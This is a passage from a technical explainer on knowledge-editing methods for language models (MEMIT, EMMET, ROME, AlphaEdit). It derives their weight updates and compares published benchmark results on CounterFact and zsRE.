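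$$K_E^T\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T)^{-1} = (\lambda I + D)^{-1} K_E^T C_0^{-1}.$$

MEMIT's update is therefore also

$$\Delta = R\,(D + \lambda I)^{-1} K_E^T C_0^{-1},$$

which is the exact batch update with $\lambda$ added to the diagonal of $D$. Kwon and colleagues call this the push-through identity and use it to show that MEMIT's update approaches the exact one as $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided that $D$ is invertible. The consequences worked out below for single edits, for EMMET and for the size of $\lambda$ go beyond their remark and are derived here from the identity.

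If $D$ has no inverse, as with 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the limit still exists, but the pseudoinverse $D^+$ replaces $D^{-1}$. The resulting matrix does the least damage of all the matrices that come as close as possible to the targets.

The identity also reduces computation. The original formula requires inverting a matrix with $d_k$ rows (16,384 in GPT-J), which Meng and colleagues identify as the step of the weight update that takes the most computation. With the second form, a program can compute $C_0^{-1}$ once and reuse it, so each update inverts only a matrix with one row per fact.

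For one fact, $D$ is the leverage $s$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{r\,k^T C_0^{-1}}{s + \lambda} = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\;\Delta_{\text{exact}}.$$

In the worked example $s = 10/9$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the edit supplies $10/19$ of the residual. The damage is proportional to the square of this fraction, so an edit that supplies half of the residual does a quarter of the damage of one that supplies all of it. The edit supplies nearly all of the residual for keys with high leverage, but little of it for keys in directions common to all text, where an edit does more damage.

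The same shrinkage applies to a batch along each eigenvector $q_i$ of $D$, with eigenvalue $\delta_i$. The update supplies the fraction $\delta_i/(\delta_i + \lambda)$ of that combination of residuals, and the damage is

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i}{(\delta_i + \lambda)^2}\,\lVert R q_i\rVert^2.$$

For the two nearly parallel keys that caused damage of 4,756, the eigenvalues were 2.43 and 0.00046. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the update supplies 96% of the residual along the first eigenvector and less than 0.5% along the second eigenvector, which is roughly the difference between the two facts. The penalized update therefore stores almost nothing of what distinguishes the two keys, the part that caused nearly all the damage.

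Each term of the sum gets smaller as $\lambda$ grows, so for a given batch of keys and targets, the exact solution does at least as much damage to the preserved outputs as a penalty does.

A fixed weighting of the output directions always cancels out of an exact edit, but with a penalty it cancels only if it applies to both the preservation term and the new-fact term. Weighting the preservation term alone, to protect the output directions that matter most for the next word, would give a different edit.

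### EMMET is MEMIT with a small penalty

EMMET's stabilized version replaces $D$ with $D + \alpha I$, where $\alpha = 0.1$. By the identity, this is MEMIT's update with $\lambda = \alpha$. The two editors solve the same problem with different weights on preservation, so comparing them means comparing two values of $\lambda$.

This explains a puzzling result in the EMMET paper. Gupta and colleagues varied the weight of the preservation term for both editors. In every model, the two editors reached the same peak score, but EMMET needed a larger weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger memorization constraint, which would require a larger weight to preserve the model equally well.

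However, rescaling $C_0$ does not change an exactly constrained edit, so any sensitivity to a weight $w$ on the preservation term has to come from $\alpha$:

$$R\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{w}D + \alpha I\Big)^{-1} K_E^T\,\tfrac{1}{w}\,C_0^{-1} = R\,(D + w\alpha I)^{-1} K_E^T C_0^{-1}.$$

EMMET with weight $w$ is therefore MEMIT with $\lambda = w\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, EMMET should reach the same peak as MEMIT at ten times the weight, which agrees with the reported equal peaks and the direction of the shift. This explanation assumes that the weight multiplies $C_0$ in EMMET as it does in MEMIT. The paper calls it the weight of the preservation term, but its formula for EMMET contains no such weight.

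### What $\lambda = 15{,}000$ means

Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. The effect of this value depends on the scale of $C_0$, which in their formula is an average over sampled tokens, $E[kk^T]$. Multiplying that average by 15,000 gives the old associations the total weight of 15,000 typical tokens, while each new fact has the weight of one. The sample had about 44 million tokens, so the old keys get nearly 3,000 times less weight than they would if they were summed.

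With $C_0$ as an average, the leverages of the sampled keys average $d_k$, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. If the key of a new fact has this average leverage, a single write supplies

$$\frac{16{,}384}{16{,}384 + 15{,}000} \approx 0.52$$

of the residual, or about half. For GPT-NeoX, whose keys have 24,576 entries, Meng and colleagues chose $\lambda = 20{,}000$, which gives 0.55. New keys also compete with each other in a large batch. If 10,000 of them were independent draws from the same normal distribution as the sampled keys, a standard approximation for random matrices lowers the average fraction in GPT-J from 52% to about 44%.

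A key's leverage could be lower or higher than the average assumed here. Averaging a key over random prefixes lowers its leverage, because the leverage of an average is at most the average of the leverages. But the last token of a name is an unusual place in a text, so its key may point in directions that are rare in running text, which would raise its leverage.

The best available evidence on this comes from Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, who wrote batches of 1,024 CounterFact facts into one layer of Llama-3-8B with different values of $\lambda$. The second column below gives the fraction of the residual that a key of average leverage would receive from a single write, with $d_k = 14{,}336$ and $C_0$ taken as an average. The other columns contain their results:

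| $\lambda$ | Expected fraction | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 92.6 | 89.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 93.4 | 89.4 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| 10,000 | 59% | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 22% | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 3% | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 |

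Raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 10,000 does not change the results, although the expected fraction falls from 99% to 59%. At $\lambda = 50{,}000$, the edits still work on 97.7% of prompts. Both results suggest that the edited keys have leverages well above the average, so $\lambda$ begins to matter only when it is several times larger than $d_k$.

The sweep also confirms the limit. EMMET with its own parameter set to zero scored 74.2, close to MEMIT's 73.5 at the three smallest values of $\lambda$. A specificity near 53 is barely better than guessing, so writing 1,024 facts almost exactly in one batch badly damaged the model. A larger penalty prevented most of that damage and even raised efficacy. The rise in efficacy is possible because the actual prompts don't have exactly the keys used in the edit. Each of those keys is an average over several prefixes, and the large weight changes needed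 to separate nearly parallel keys also magnify the difference between the average and the key of any single prompt.

Yoon and colleagues also list $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$ in the sweep, with scores above 94, but these rows repeat their single-edit results digit for digit and are probably a copying error. When they raised EMMET's parameter from 0 to 0.01, efficacy fell from 94.1 to 70.6 while specificity stayed near 53. Whether that parameter is $\alpha$ or a weight on preservation, the identity implies that raising it should shrink the edit and damage the layer less, so specificity should have improved. Their formula for EMMET has no such parameter, so it may enter the computation in some other way.

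On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found the trade-off that the formula implies. As $\lambda$ increased, specificity and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and generalization fell. The overall score peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT also differs from ROME in that it edits several successive layers instead of one.

To choose which layers of GPT-J to edit, Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 501 facts with the MLP blocks at the subject's last token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a hidden state in an early layer then had much less effect than it did without the freezing, which suggests that much of the effect passes through the later MLP blocks. This reduction faded after layer 8. Freezing the attention blocks instead made little difference. Meng and colleagues therefore edit layers 3 to 8.

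Each layer takes an equal share of whatever is still missing at the last edited layer, $L$. If $z$ is the target hidden state there and $h^L$ the current one, the residual for layer $l$ is

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}.$$

Meng and colleagues spread the edit over several layers because, they say, models are more robust when parameter changes are small. The preservation term makes this more precise. If $n$ layers each supply $r/n$ to a key with the same leverage $s$, the damage in each layer is $\lVert r\rVert^2/(n^2 s)$, and the total is $\lVert r\rVert^2/(ns)$, a factor of $n$ smaller than for one layer. But the layers all add to the same hidden state. If a token's key overlaps with the edited key equally in every layer, the changes to that token's hidden state add up to what a single-layer edit would have caused. Spreading helps to the extent that the overlaps vary from layer to layer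 and partly cancel.

It also makes up for the shortfall that the penalty leaves. Suppose that each layer supplies 52% of its assigned residual, as in the estimate for GPT-J, and that changes reach layer 8 intact. Since the program measures the remaining gap before each edit, six layers together supply

$$1 - \Big(1 - \tfrac{0.52}{6}\Big)\Big(1 - \tfrac{0.52}{5}\Big)\cdots\Big(1 - \tfrac{0.52}{1}\Big) \approx 0.79$$

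of the change, compared with 0.52 for one layer. With exact constraints, one layer would supply everything and there would be no shortfall to correct.

Meng and colleagues tested five sets of layers and found that editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity together. Editing late layers, where causal tracing had shown little effect, worked considerably worse.

The equal shares are harder to justify. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 200 CounterFact facts on three models. They replaced one layer's output with the value that MEMIT assigns to it and measured how much the probability of the new object rose. The increase was close to 1 at the last edited layer, but below 0.7 at every earlier layer and below 0.1 at the first. When they searched for a separate target at each layer, the increase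 was close to 1 at every layer.

A low score at the first layer is weak evidence, since a fifth or a sixth of the change isn't meant to produce the new object alone. The similarity between the two kinds of targets is stronger evidence. It falls with distance from the last layer, so a vector computed for layer 8 is evidently the wrong target for layer 3. Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the weights. The bound grows with that distance, though they acknowledge that the error itself may not. They instead edit only the first and last of the chosen layers and compute a separate target for each. In 12 experiments with successive batches, this improved MEMIT and three related editors by 35.59% on average.

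Gupta and colleagues treat spreading edits over several layers as separate from the objective, because the least-squares problem concerns one matrix and the program divides the residual only after solving that problem. ROME can therefore spread its edits over several layers, and MEMIT can edit just one. Earlier comparisons used ROME on one layer and MEMIT on several, so nobody could tell whether the objective or the number of layers was responsible for the results.

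### ROME and MEMIT on equal terms

Gupta and colleagues separated the two by running both editors both ways on 1,000 CounterFact facts, one fact at a time. Efficacy was above 99.5% in every case, and the table gives the other scores:

| Model and editor | Generalization, one layer | Specificity, one layer | Score, one layer | Generalization, several layers | Specificity, several layers | Score, several layers |
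|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 97.9 | 75.3 | 89.6 | 97.8 | 76.2 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 97.9 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 97.6 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 97.3 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.1 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 97.1 | 82.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 96.7 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 98.1 | 77.6 | 90.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 91.7 | 82.8 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 77.8 | 90.6 |

ROME and MEMIT perform almost the same in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In Llama-2 with one layer edited, MEMIT generalizes less well than ROME and is slightly more specific, as would be expected if it adds noticeably less than the full residual. Spreading the edit over several layers raises MEMIT's generalization by 6.3 points and ROME's by only 1.4, which fits the idea that the additional layers supply the part of the residual that the penalty leaves out.

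The GPT-J rows are further evidence against the assumption of average leverage. If MEMIT had supplied only half of the residual in one layer, the new object's probability should have been lower. Yet on the edited prompt it exceeded the old object's probability by an average of 99.8 percentage points with both editors. To receive 95% of its residual at $\lambda = 15{,}000$, a key needs a leverage of 285,000, about 17 times the average. Gupta and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, so their $\lambda$ was probably 15,000 too, and the edited keys must then have had very high leverage. The estimate of one half applies to a typical token, but apparently not to the last token of a subject's name.

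Meng and colleagues compared ROME on one layer with MEMIT on six. For small numbers of edits to GPT-J, ROME generalized better and was slightly less specific. They thought this was "likely" due to ROME's exact constraint, but the table makes that doubtful, since the difference in GPT-J nearly disappears when both methods edit the same layer. The difference they found may have come from the choice of layers or from the search for the target, where only ROME used the KL term and only MEMIT capped the size of the change.

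### Large batches and general abilities

Spreading the edit across several layers matters more for batches. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could edit a single layer with up to 1,024 facts at once in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, editing several layers gave better results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

They then compared EMMET with MEMIT in batches of 4 to 10,000 facts on CounterFact and zsRE. The scores were almost identical. In Llama-2, MEMIT scored slightly higher when both methods edited one layer, and EMMET did when both edited several.

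Gupta and colleagues had hoped for a larger difference. Earlier work had found that edited models get worse at unrelated tasks, and they suspected that MEMIT's approximate memorization was the cause. They thought exact edits might leave other knowledge and skills intact. To test this, they edited Llama-2 with five separate batches of 256 facts and measured its performance on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a sentence, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Both editors degraded the model to a similar extent.

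Their explanation is that the key used in an edit is an average over several phrasings and only approximates the ideal key for the fact, so matching the target exactly for that key brings no benefit. They also suggest that editing may be close to the limit of what this objective can achieve.

The averaged key is a good reason not to expect an exact constraint to improve memorization, and the Llama-3 results support this. But it does not explain why the two editors damage the model equally, and the identity makes such an explanation unnecessary. EMMET with $\alpha = 0.1$ is MEMIT with $\lambda = 0.1$ if the scale of $C_0$ is the same. When the eigenvalues of $D$ are much larger than either editor's $\lambda$, both editors give nearly the exact solution, so they must behave alike. The original hypothesis also had the effect at the edited layer backwards, because an exact edit disturbs the preserved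 outputs at least as much as an approximate edit with the same keys and targets.

The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the objective has reached its limit. The experiments compared two points on a curve that is flat for much of its length. The Llama-3 sweep covered values further along the curve, and the overall score rose by 13 points between $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 50{,}000$.

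### Ten thousand facts at once

When MEMIT appeared in 2022, earlier editors had written at most a few dozen facts into a model. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 into GPT-J. These are their results on zsRE, whose facts are true:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
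| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT reached an efficacy of 98.9 and a generalization of 88.6, while specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7. ROME scored about 50 on all three, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning had an efficacy of 99.4, but the model could no longer write fluent text.

Meng and colleagues ran ROME 10,000 times in a row on the same weights, and it had begun to deteriorate by the 32nd edit. EMMET later showed that an almost exact edit can handle batches of 10,000 facts when it writes them all together, so ROME's collapse is not evidence against exact constraints as such.

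Two demonstrations came closer to practical use. Meng and colleagues added the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J within days of the vote, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They also added the constellations of 289 stars, raising the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

MEMIT is still a standard starting point. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used it to write batches of 500 facts into models that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. They did not change the weight update. Edits succeeded when the new object was a single token but failed more often as the object got longer, because the search for the target value covered only the case where the whole answer was masked. Including partly filled answers in the search restored much of the performance.

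Success with large batches led researchers to measure progress by batch size, which Yoon and colleagues questioned. They wrote 4,096 facts into Llama-3-8B using different batch sizes, from a single batch of 4,096 to 4,096 successive single-fact edits. The single large batch gave the worst efficacy and generalization, though it preserved neighboring facts better. Four successive batches of 1,024 gave the best balance with both MEMIT and EMMET.

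For MEMIT, the choice of $\lambda$ may have influenced this result. Yoon and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on batches of 1,024 and kept that value for other batch sizes. In a batch of 4,096, the same $\lambda$ weighs the same old associations against four times as many new facts, so a fair comparison would tune it for each batch size. This objection does not apply to EMMET, whose parameter they set to zero, and EMMET also performed best at the same batch size as MEMIT.

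## Making preservation the strict requirement

ROME stores new facts exactly and MEMIT stores them approximately, but both let the outputs for old keys change a little. An editing method could instead require that the outputs for old keys not change at all, and fit the new facts as well as that condition allows. AlphaEdit is the best-known attempt at this. With the usual number of sampled old keys, however, the strict condition rules out every edit, so AlphaEdit has to relax it.

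### Four combinations

Preservation and memorization can each be exact or approximate, which gives four kinds of edit:

| | New facts exact | New facts approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs approximate | ROME, and EMMET without its added term | MEMIT, and EMMET with its added term |
| Old outputs exact | Possible only if $C_0$ has no inverse and the new keys have components that no old key has | What AlphaEdit aims for |

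Exact preservation means $\hat W K_0 = W_0 K_0$, or $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Multiplying on the right by $K_0^T$ gives $\Delta C_0 = 0$. If $C_0$ has full rank, it is invertible, so $\Delta = 0$ and no nonzero edit preserves every sampled output.

The derivation of ROME's update assumed that $C_0$ is invertible, which means that the preserved keys include $d_k$ independent ones and therefore span the whole key space. If an edited matrix gives the same outputs as the original for these keys, it gives the same outputs for every other key too. So when ROME's formula applies, no edit that changes any output can preserve the old associations exactly.

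If $C_0$ does not have full rank, some nonzero directions $u$ satisfy $C_0 u = 0$. Since $u^T C_0 u = \lVert K_0^T u \rVert^2$, these are the directions orthogonal to every preserved key. They form the left null space of $K_0$. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a key orthogonally onto this space. It is symmetric, and $P^2 = P$ because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. An update $\Delta$ preserves all the old outputs if and only if $\Delta = \Delta P$.

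For a new fact with residual $r$, the constraint $\Delta k = r$ becomes $\Delta P k = r$. A solution exists only if $Pk$ is not zero (or if $r$ is). The solution with the smallest weight change is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^T P}{k^T P k},$$

which is ROME's update with $P$ in place of $C_0^{-1}$. It is also what ROME's update tends to if we replace $C_0$ with $C_0 + \varepsilon I$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero, because $\varepsilon\,(C_0 + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$ tends to $P$. A batch with arbitrary targets needs the columns of $PK_E$ to be linearly independent, so it can't contain more facts than the null space has dimensions.

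### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

AlphaEdit starts from the eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $C_0$. *AlphaEdit* notes that the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so the program treats every eigenvalue up to a threshold $\tau = 10^{-2}$ as if it were zero. It collects the corresponding eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and forms

$$P = \hat U \hat U^T = \sum_{\mu_i \le \tau} u_i u_i^T.$$

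The editor needs to compute $P$ only once per layer, since it doesn't depend on the new facts.

The next step replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$ everywhere in MEMIT's objective. If $P$ really projected onto the null space, the preservation term would now be zero, so AlphaEdit drops it. Two other terms take its place:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W_0 + \Delta P)K_E - V_E \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2.$$

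The term $\lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$ keeps the weight change small. The last one protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. In a sequence of edits, $W_0$ stands for the weights just before the current batch. Setting the gradient to zero gives the update

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_E^T P\,\big(K_p K_p^T P + K_E K_E^T P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists. A product such as $K_E K_E^T P$ has the same eigenvalues as $P K_E K_E^T P$, none of which is negative, so adding $I$ makes every eigenvalue at least 1. The proof in the paper's appendix calls such products positive semidefinite, which isn't quite right because they are not symmetric in general.

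For a single fact and no earlier edits, the update simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^T P}{1 + \lVert Pk \rVert^2},$$

and the edit supplies a fraction $\lVert Pk \rVert^2 / (1 + \lVert Pk \rVert^2)$ of the residual. Memorization is therefore approximate, as in MEMIT. *AlphaEdit* describes the new objective as free of the trade-off between old and new knowledge. The trade-off has moved to the term for the size of the weight change.

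The three kinds of editor differ in how they weight each direction of the key. ROME and MEMIT use a weight of $1/\mu_i$. AlphaEdit uses a hard cutoff instead, with a weight of 1 when $\mu_i$ is below the threshold and 0 when it is above. An editor that replaces $C_0$ with the identity matrix gives every direction a weight of 1.

### Results after 2,000 edits

*AlphaEdit* reports a test with 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches of 100. These are the results on CounterFact for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and RECT, which limits damage by setting the smaller entries of each weight change to zero:

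| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
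| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RECT | 92.2 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is very large on Llama-3. On GPT-J, the two are nearly level on efficacy and generalization, but AlphaEdit leads on specificity. Llama-3 also kept its scores on six language-understanding tests through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the other editors' scores were falling toward zero by 2,000. After an edit that placed Lower Assam in Romania, one MEMIT-edited model only repeated the word "Romania", while the models edited with AlphaEdit still wrote readable but odd sentences.

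But specificity on Llama-3 fell by more than 21 points, so AlphaEdit did not leave related facts untouched. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the projector, since AlphaEdit drops $C_0$ from the formula and adds a penalty on the size of the weight change. AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits may have given it a further advantage. The paper shows MEMIT's formula with such a term, but the experiments used the rival editors' original code, and MEMIT's original formula has no such term.

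### What remains of the guarantee

In the worked example, the preserved keys are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $C_0$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. Neither is zero, so exact preservation allows no edit. Suppose that we set the threshold to 1 and treat the weaker direction as null. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pk = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{r\,k^T P}{k^T P k} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

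This update stores the new fact exactly and leaves the output for $(3, 0)$ unchanged. But the output for $(0, 1)$ rises by 2, so the damage is 4, compared with 3.6 for ROME's update. AlphaEdit's own formula, which includes the penalty on weight size, adds only half of the residual and causes damage of 1. Halving ROME's update would store just as much of the fact and cause damage of 0.9.

The projected update can't win this comparison for any single fact, because ROME's update does the least possible damage among all updates that supply the same residual. What the threshold does provide is an upper limit. For an exact fit, the damage is

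$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert Pk \rVert^4} \sum_{\mu_i \le \tau} \mu_i\,(u_i^T k)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\tau\,\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert Pk \rVert^2}.$$

The worked example reaches this limit, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lVert Pk \rVert = 1$. A lower threshold reduces $\tau$, but it also removes more of the key, which shrinks $\lVert Pk \rVert$ and increases the required weight change. The threshold is also meaningful only relative to the scale of $C_0$. If we compute $C_0$ as a sum over tokens instead of an average, its eigenvalues grow by a factor of millions, and a threshold of 0.01 would leave far fewer directions open, or none.

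*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measures this damage in a real model. It defines knowledge leakage as $\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F$, the square root of the preservation term, and tracks the leakage of the accumulated change over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. With AlphaEdit, leakage was never zero, kept growing, and often exceeded MEMIT's, both with and without the term for earlier edits. The paper gives the same explanation as above, that $C_0$ usually has full rank, so each edit in the approximate null space disturbs the old outputs a little.

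MEMIT has an advantage on this measure because its objective penalizes the same quantity. The comparison also doesn't hold efficacy constant, and an editor that stores less of each new fact changes the old outputs less. Still, the measurement contradicts the claim that the projection leaves the old outputs unchanged.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to put the preservation term back and keep the projector:

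$$\Delta = R K_E^T P\,\big(\lambda_2 I + (K_E K_E^T + \lambda_1 C_0)P\big)^{-1}.$$

Their full method also recomputes the projector from time to time, so that it covers the keys of earlier edits too. They tested it with 5,000 edits, one fact at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. With both the restored preservation term and the recomputed projector, efficacy on CounterFact was 89.0% in Llama-3-8B and 90.3% in Qwen3-4B. Leaving out either one reduced it to zero in both models. In GPT-J, neither change made much difference, and efficacy stayed between 95.9% and 96.6%.

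In the same test, MEMIT also included the term for earlier edits. It reached 87.1% on Llama-3, where AlphaEdit had fallen to zero, but only 74.5% on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit reached 95.9%. So the large gap on Llama-3 in AlphaEdit's own results does not hold generally for the two objectives.

A true null space exists when the sample is small. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit's formula to correct errors in classifiers of medical images. They protected 500 images, with one key for each, so any layer whose keys have more than 500 entries has directions orthogonal to every protected key. The edits fixed nearly all the errors. But exact preservation was possible only because the sample was too small to represent everything the classifier could do, and accuracy on new images fell in five of six tasks, by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning reduced it by as much as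 57 points. Protecting more images made the loss from editing smaller.

### Whether the projector does anything

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined which component of AlphaEdit protects the model. They found that the default projector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is close to the identity matrix. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions have eigenvalues above the threshold, and the edit can use all the others.

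The projector can still help, because the few directions it removes have the most energy, and changes there do the most damage. In the earlier example with 99 tokens of a common fact and one of a rare fact, removing a single direction protects 99% of the sample. The projector makes no difference only if the edited keys already have little energy in those directions, so that $Pk$ is almost the same as $k$. The high leverage of subject keys suggests this may often be true.

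The ablation is better evidence. When Yang and colleagues switched off the projector and kept the weight penalty the same, efficacy, generalization and specificity barely changed over most of the range they tested. The penalty's strength $\lambda$, which is 1 in the formula above, mattered much more. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude from batch to batch, and all three scores collapsed. At $10^{-4}$ there were large spikes. From $10^{-3}$ upward, the changes stayed bounded.

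The penalty prevents a collapse, but its exact strength matters little once it is strong enough. Between $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 1$, AlphaEdit's average score changed by 0.8 points on Llama-3, 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper's text gives 0.81 as the maximum change, but its table shows the larger change for Qwen.)

Two other results in the paper suggest that the projector does have some effect. With $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 74.95 on Llama-3. An editor with the same penalty but no projector scored 72.22, with nearly the same efficacy and generalization. The 2.7-point difference is large compared with the variation in AlphaEdit's specificity between random seeds, which was about 0.3. But the two scores come from single runs in separate experiments, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

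To test whether the default threshold was too lenient, Yang and colleagues lowered it so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. They concluded that the removed directions also carry information that the edit needs. This fits the single-fact formula, in which the edit supplies a smaller fraction of the residual as $\lVert Pk \rVert$ shrinks. Weakening the weight penalty at the same time would restore some of the efficacy but require larger weight changes.

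None of this makes AlphaEdit a weak editor. Yang and colleagues compared 13 editors after about 1,000 successive CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These are the averages of efficacy, generalization and specificity for five of them:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 46.2 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| MEMIT | 49.4 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.9 | 58.8 | 74.1 |
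| AlphaEdit | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| FisherEdit | 88.8 | 79.2 | 84.1 |

AlphaEdit came second on all three models, as it did on two other datasets, and the editors below it were usually far behind. The FisherEdit experiments also show that most of this lead comes from the penalty on weight changes and the term for earlier edits. The variant that keeps both of these but uses neither a projector nor $C_0$ averaged 87.7 on Llama-3, the same as AlphaEdit with its default settings.

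This fits the finding of Liu, Si and colleagues that the inverse of $C_0$ makes edits less robust to rewording. AlphaEdit doesn't favor the directions with the least energy over others below the threshold, which may be why it can generalize well even when it does more damage as measured by the preservation term.

### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit's published code on the three original models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all within about one percentage point of the published values on CounterFact and within about two points on zsRE.

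Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the two scores for generated text. Fluency, which falls when a text repeats itself, was 8% to 15% lower than published. Consistency, which measures how closely the text resembles a Wikipedia article about the new object, was 3.4 on Llama-3 instead of the published 32.4. The unedited model scored only 3.6, so at least part of the fault was in the code. A function for generating text in batches handled prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing it fixed the unedited models' scores, but the edited models still generated incoherent text, and they could not determine whether the remaining fault was in the code or in the edits.

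They also tried five models that the original paper had not tested:

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit because the unedited model was already close to guessing, which suggests that the test did not parse its answers correctly. The Gemma-2 failure is more interesting. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of the MLP block before adding it to the hidden state, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this step breaks the assumptions behind the projection. But if the output of $W_{proj}$ for an old key doesn't change, its normalized version doesn't change either. Normalization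 could interfere with memorization, however, because the vector added to the hidden state is no longer the one the edit produced. The same would apply to ROME and MEMIT.

Finally, they extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, no better than guessing. At 10,000, it was 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama-3-8B, but still near 48% in the other two. Editing more facts should not restore thousands that a model has already lost. GPT-J's scores on language-understanding tests also did not collapse around 5,000 edits, and Liu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 95.9% at that point, though with one fact per edit. GPT-J's low value at 5,000 is probably an error in the evaluation.

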